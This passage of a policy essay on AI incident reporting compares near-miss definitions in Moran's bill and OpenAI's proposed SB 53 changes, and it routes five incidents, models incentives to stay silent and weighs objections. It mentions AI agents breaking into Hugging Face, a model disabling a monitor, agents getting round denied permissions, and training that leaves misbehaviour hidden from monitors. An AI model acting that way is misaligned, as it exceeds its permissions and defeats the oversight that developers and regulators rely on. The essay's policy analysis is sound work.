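The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill, offers a promising definition of a near miss. A company would have to report one if serious harm was reasonably likely and only luck prevented it, for example because a user lacked the skill to exploit what a model had provided. This clause would not require a report if the company's own safeguards had prevented the harm. The NRC makes a similar exception when one pump fails but a second, identical pump could have done the job.

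Whether the company's defences caught the problem seems a good way to decide which incidents to report to the government. If an engineer noticed a disabled monitor only because she happened to open the right window, the company was lucky and the government should know. The company would not need to tell the government if a second monitor had automatically flagged the disabled one, because its defences would have worked.

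Another clause in the bill makes this distinction much less useful. It would require a report within seven days whenever a model's behaviour suggests that it is trying to evade oversight, get around safeguards or gain unauthorised access. The main exception is for some behaviour that tests deliberately provoke. The clause sets no minimum severity, so a developer might have to file several reports a day about a coding agent that tries another route when it is denied permission. Yet the bill does not clearly cover the pharmacy customer's death, because its categories concern control of models, their weights and dangerous capabilities.

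### OpenAI's narrower request

OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 on 21 August 2026, a month after admitting that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It had lobbied against the law the year before. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major lab to call for changes to the law.

OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's definition, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

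This definition fits the break-in well, and the word "could" would extend it to some failed attempts. But it covers none of the other four events. A human hacker carried out the theft, the disabled monitor belonged to the developer, and neither the shared flaw nor the death involved a break-in. The definition would also exclude OpenAI's wiki incident, in which the agents stole nothing. OpenAI separately asked for stronger measures to stop models from getting around a developer's internal controls. Those measures might prevent another monitor from being disabled, but they would not necessarily lead to a report if it happened.

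It is also unclear whether OpenAI wants companies to report what the monitoring finds. The monitoring would be useful anyway, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. California could combine OpenAI's monitoring duty with a list of reportable events closer to Kara's.

Strict monitoring might also benefit OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, said it could create a "moat" because smaller developers would struggle to pay the costs, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made the same argument about costs in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. It has since backed four more California bills, including one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors (Washington Examiner,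 *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*).

The cost argument applies much more to monitoring than to reporting. A start-up may find it expensive to watch every training run, but a short report on a theft it already knows about should cost little.

### Where the five reports could go

The table shows where each rule would send the five reports. "Industry" means a confidential exchange among developers.

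| Event | By severity | By purpose | Serious events to both | Near misses to government too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Industry, unless the law lists theft as serious | Facts to a regulator, analysis to a learning body | Both | Both |
| Break-in | Industry | Facts to a regulator, analysis to a learning body | Both | Both |
| Disabled monitor | Industry | Learning body | Depends on the definition of "serious" | Both |
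| Shared flaw | Industry | Learning body | Industry | Industry, unless it causes a near miss |
| Death | Government | Facts to a regulator, analysis to a learning body | Both | Both |

A combination would work better than any one of these rules. The exchange should get the technical lessons from all five events, because other developers could use them. Government should get reports of events that caused serious harm or avoided it only by luck, and of every theft of weights and every break-in. The next table shows one way to arrange this. Most of its deadlines come from existing or proposed schemes, including New York's 72 hours, the EU's 10 days for a death and SAFE's four business days.

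| Event | Recipient | Clock | Secrecy | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Police and regulator; the exchange gets the thief's method | 24 hours for police and regulator; the exchange once police agree | Confidential until the company closes the gap, then a public notice | Officials inspect the company's security; other developers look for the same gap |
| Break-in | Supplier, regulator and exchange | Supplier at once; regulator within 72 hours; exchange within four business days | Public account within 30 days; the supplier may stay unnamed | Independent investigators read the logs |
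| Disabled monitor | Exchange; regulator too if only luck exposed it | Exchange within four business days; regulator within 15 days | Confidential, but the regulator publishes yearly totals | The exchange looks for similar cases; the regulator may ask for the logs |
| Shared flaw | Exchange; government testers too if the flaw could help someone make a weapon | As soon as the researcher confirms it | Confidential until the affected companies fix it | Each company retests its model and confirms the repair |
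| Death | Regulator; the exchange gets the lessons | 10 days, or 24 hours if others are in danger | Public report without personal details | Independent investigation; the regulator checks the repair |

The 24-hour deadline for reporting the theft is stricter than any current rule for a theft that has not yet endangered anyone. It seems justified because police have the best chance of finding the copy before the thief passes it on.

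Companies would not need to send government individual reports of near misses that their own safeguards stopped. Large developers could, with little extra work, add a count of these events to the internal-use summaries they already send California. Arnold and Llerena likewise favour periodic reports when nothing is urgent, and would let companies anonymise and combine them.

### When silence is cheaper

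A company may still do better by saying nothing. Suppose that California required a report on the break-in and that the developer cared only about money. Reporting would cost it $3 million. Of this, $1 million would go on staff time, lawyers and bad publicity, and $2 million is the fines and damages it would expect to pay because of what the report revealed. (These disclosure costs are invented.)

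If the company stayed silent, it would pay nothing unless somebody found out, in which case it would pay the same $3 million plus SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million for failing to report. Silence would cost *p* × $4 million on average, where *p* is the chance of discovery. That is less than $3 million whenever *p* is below 75 per cent.

A safe harbour would remove the $2 million only for a company that reported. Reporting would then cost $1 million, and staying silent would be cheaper only if *p* was below 25 per cent.

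Daily penalties would make an even bigger difference. The FRONTIER Act would allow a penalty of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. If the company had to pay the maximum for 30 days of silence, discovery would cost it $33 million. The table shows how low the chance of discovery would have to be for silence to cost less than reporting.

| Penalty for not reporting | No safe harbour | Safe harbour |
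|---|---|---|
| $1 million once | 75 per cent | 25 per cent |
| $1 million a day for 30 days | 9 per cent | 3 per cent |

Courts might impose much less than the maximum penalty, and a company caught hiding an incident might lose customers' trust. But if the chance of discovery were only 1 per cent, staying silent would be cheaper in all four cases. A safe harbour therefore cannot replace Kara's proposals on tracing agents, preserving data and independent investigation, which would make discovery more likely.

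Moran's bill contains a very generous safe harbour. Nobody could use a company's report as evidence against it in court, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate it or bring an enforcement action. Officials could still use the report to deal with a danger or to enforce the reporting duty itself. The company would remain liable for anything that others could prove without the report.

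This protection is much broader than what American pilots get, because Moran's bill does not exclude deliberate violations, accidents or crimes. A company that knowingly ran a reckless test could keep its own account out of court by reporting the result. Independent evidence would be a weak safeguard because nearly all the evidence about an AI incident may be in the company's logs.

A narrower version would protect prompt reports of near misses that the company did not intend. Wei and Heim find a consensus among researchers that people who report their own near misses should not be punished, because nobody was harmed. This version would protect a report of the disabled monitor but not a report of the death.

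Thierer warned that incident reports could also lead to lawsuits. Jeanmarie argued that a well-designed system would reduce this risk, because a company that took part in safety monitoring and acted on the lessons could show that it had behaved reasonably. This is plausible for a company that fixed its problem, but one that reported a flaw and didn't fix it would have created evidence against itself.

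### Objections

A regulator that depends on companies for information may start to see incidents as they do. Wei and Heim note that aviation's voluntary programmes rely on close relations with industry, which might raise fears of this kind of regulatory capture in AI. The Frontier Model Forum wants the companies that must report to help define what is reportable. They should be able to comment, since they know the technology, but the American car industry shows the risk of loose definitions. When it was unclear which safety documents they had to give the regulator, manufacturers sent confusing answers and denied that defects existed or affected safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problem in question. The regulator should therefore write the final definition and be able to tighten it without a new law.

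A more practical worry is that reports could overwhelm the agency that receives them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, so ten harmful events a year could mean 3,000 near misses. That would be a lot for a state emergency office, but NASA handles about four times that many aviation reports every month. Any agency that received AI reports would need enough analysts to handle them. Sending it only the near misses that luck prevented from becoming disasters would also reduce the number.

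Government files on unfixed flaws would attract hackers and might leak. Moran's bill would add to the risk by requiring the Commerce Department to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about reports, within 48 hours in urgent cases. Officials need to know that a flaw exists and how serious it is, but they rarely need the prompt that exploits it. The developer could keep the prompt and let government testers try it at its offices. But secrecy also has a drawback, Ben Colman of the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender told Bloomberg Government, because when companies hide breaches, only the attackers know about them.

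Duplicate filing will get worse in 2027, when a developer may have to report one incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU on different forms with different deadlines. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each to the right agency. To reduce duplication, AI regulators could similarly agree on one form for the basic facts and a single place to send it.

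The FRONTIER Act would reduce duplication by replacing the state reports with a federal one and letting state attorneys general choose to receive copies. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill does not tie the loss of state powers to the new federal duties. If a court struck down the federal reporting rules, the states might still be unable to enforce their own.

The Forum argues that companies will share less if they expect to be penalised for it. Danish pilots shared less when their reports became public, so the concern is reasonable. A safe harbour for near misses would address much of this concern. However, the railway companies stayed out of a confidential system, so some developers would probably share little even with full protection.

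Pressure to file fewer reports could also affect how companies train their models. *Congress moves at tech pace* warns that training a model against the misbehaviour that monitors catch may select for misbehaviour that monitors miss. A fall in reports could then mean either that the model is safer or that its problems are better hidden. A regulator should therefore not reward a company just for filing few reports, and should ask how thoroughly the company looked for misbehaviour.

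Finally, a company might argue that it need not report an incident to the government because it has already told the Forum or described the incident on its own website. The law should rule this out explicitly, because companies take advantage of exemptions. Some American states used to excuse companies from reporting the theft of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report thefts in which the hacker had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent, according to a study by Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

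The law can protect what a company tells its competitors about an incident and still require the company to report the incident to the government. A developer that has told the other Forum members how a thief got in should still have to tell the government that its weights were stolen.
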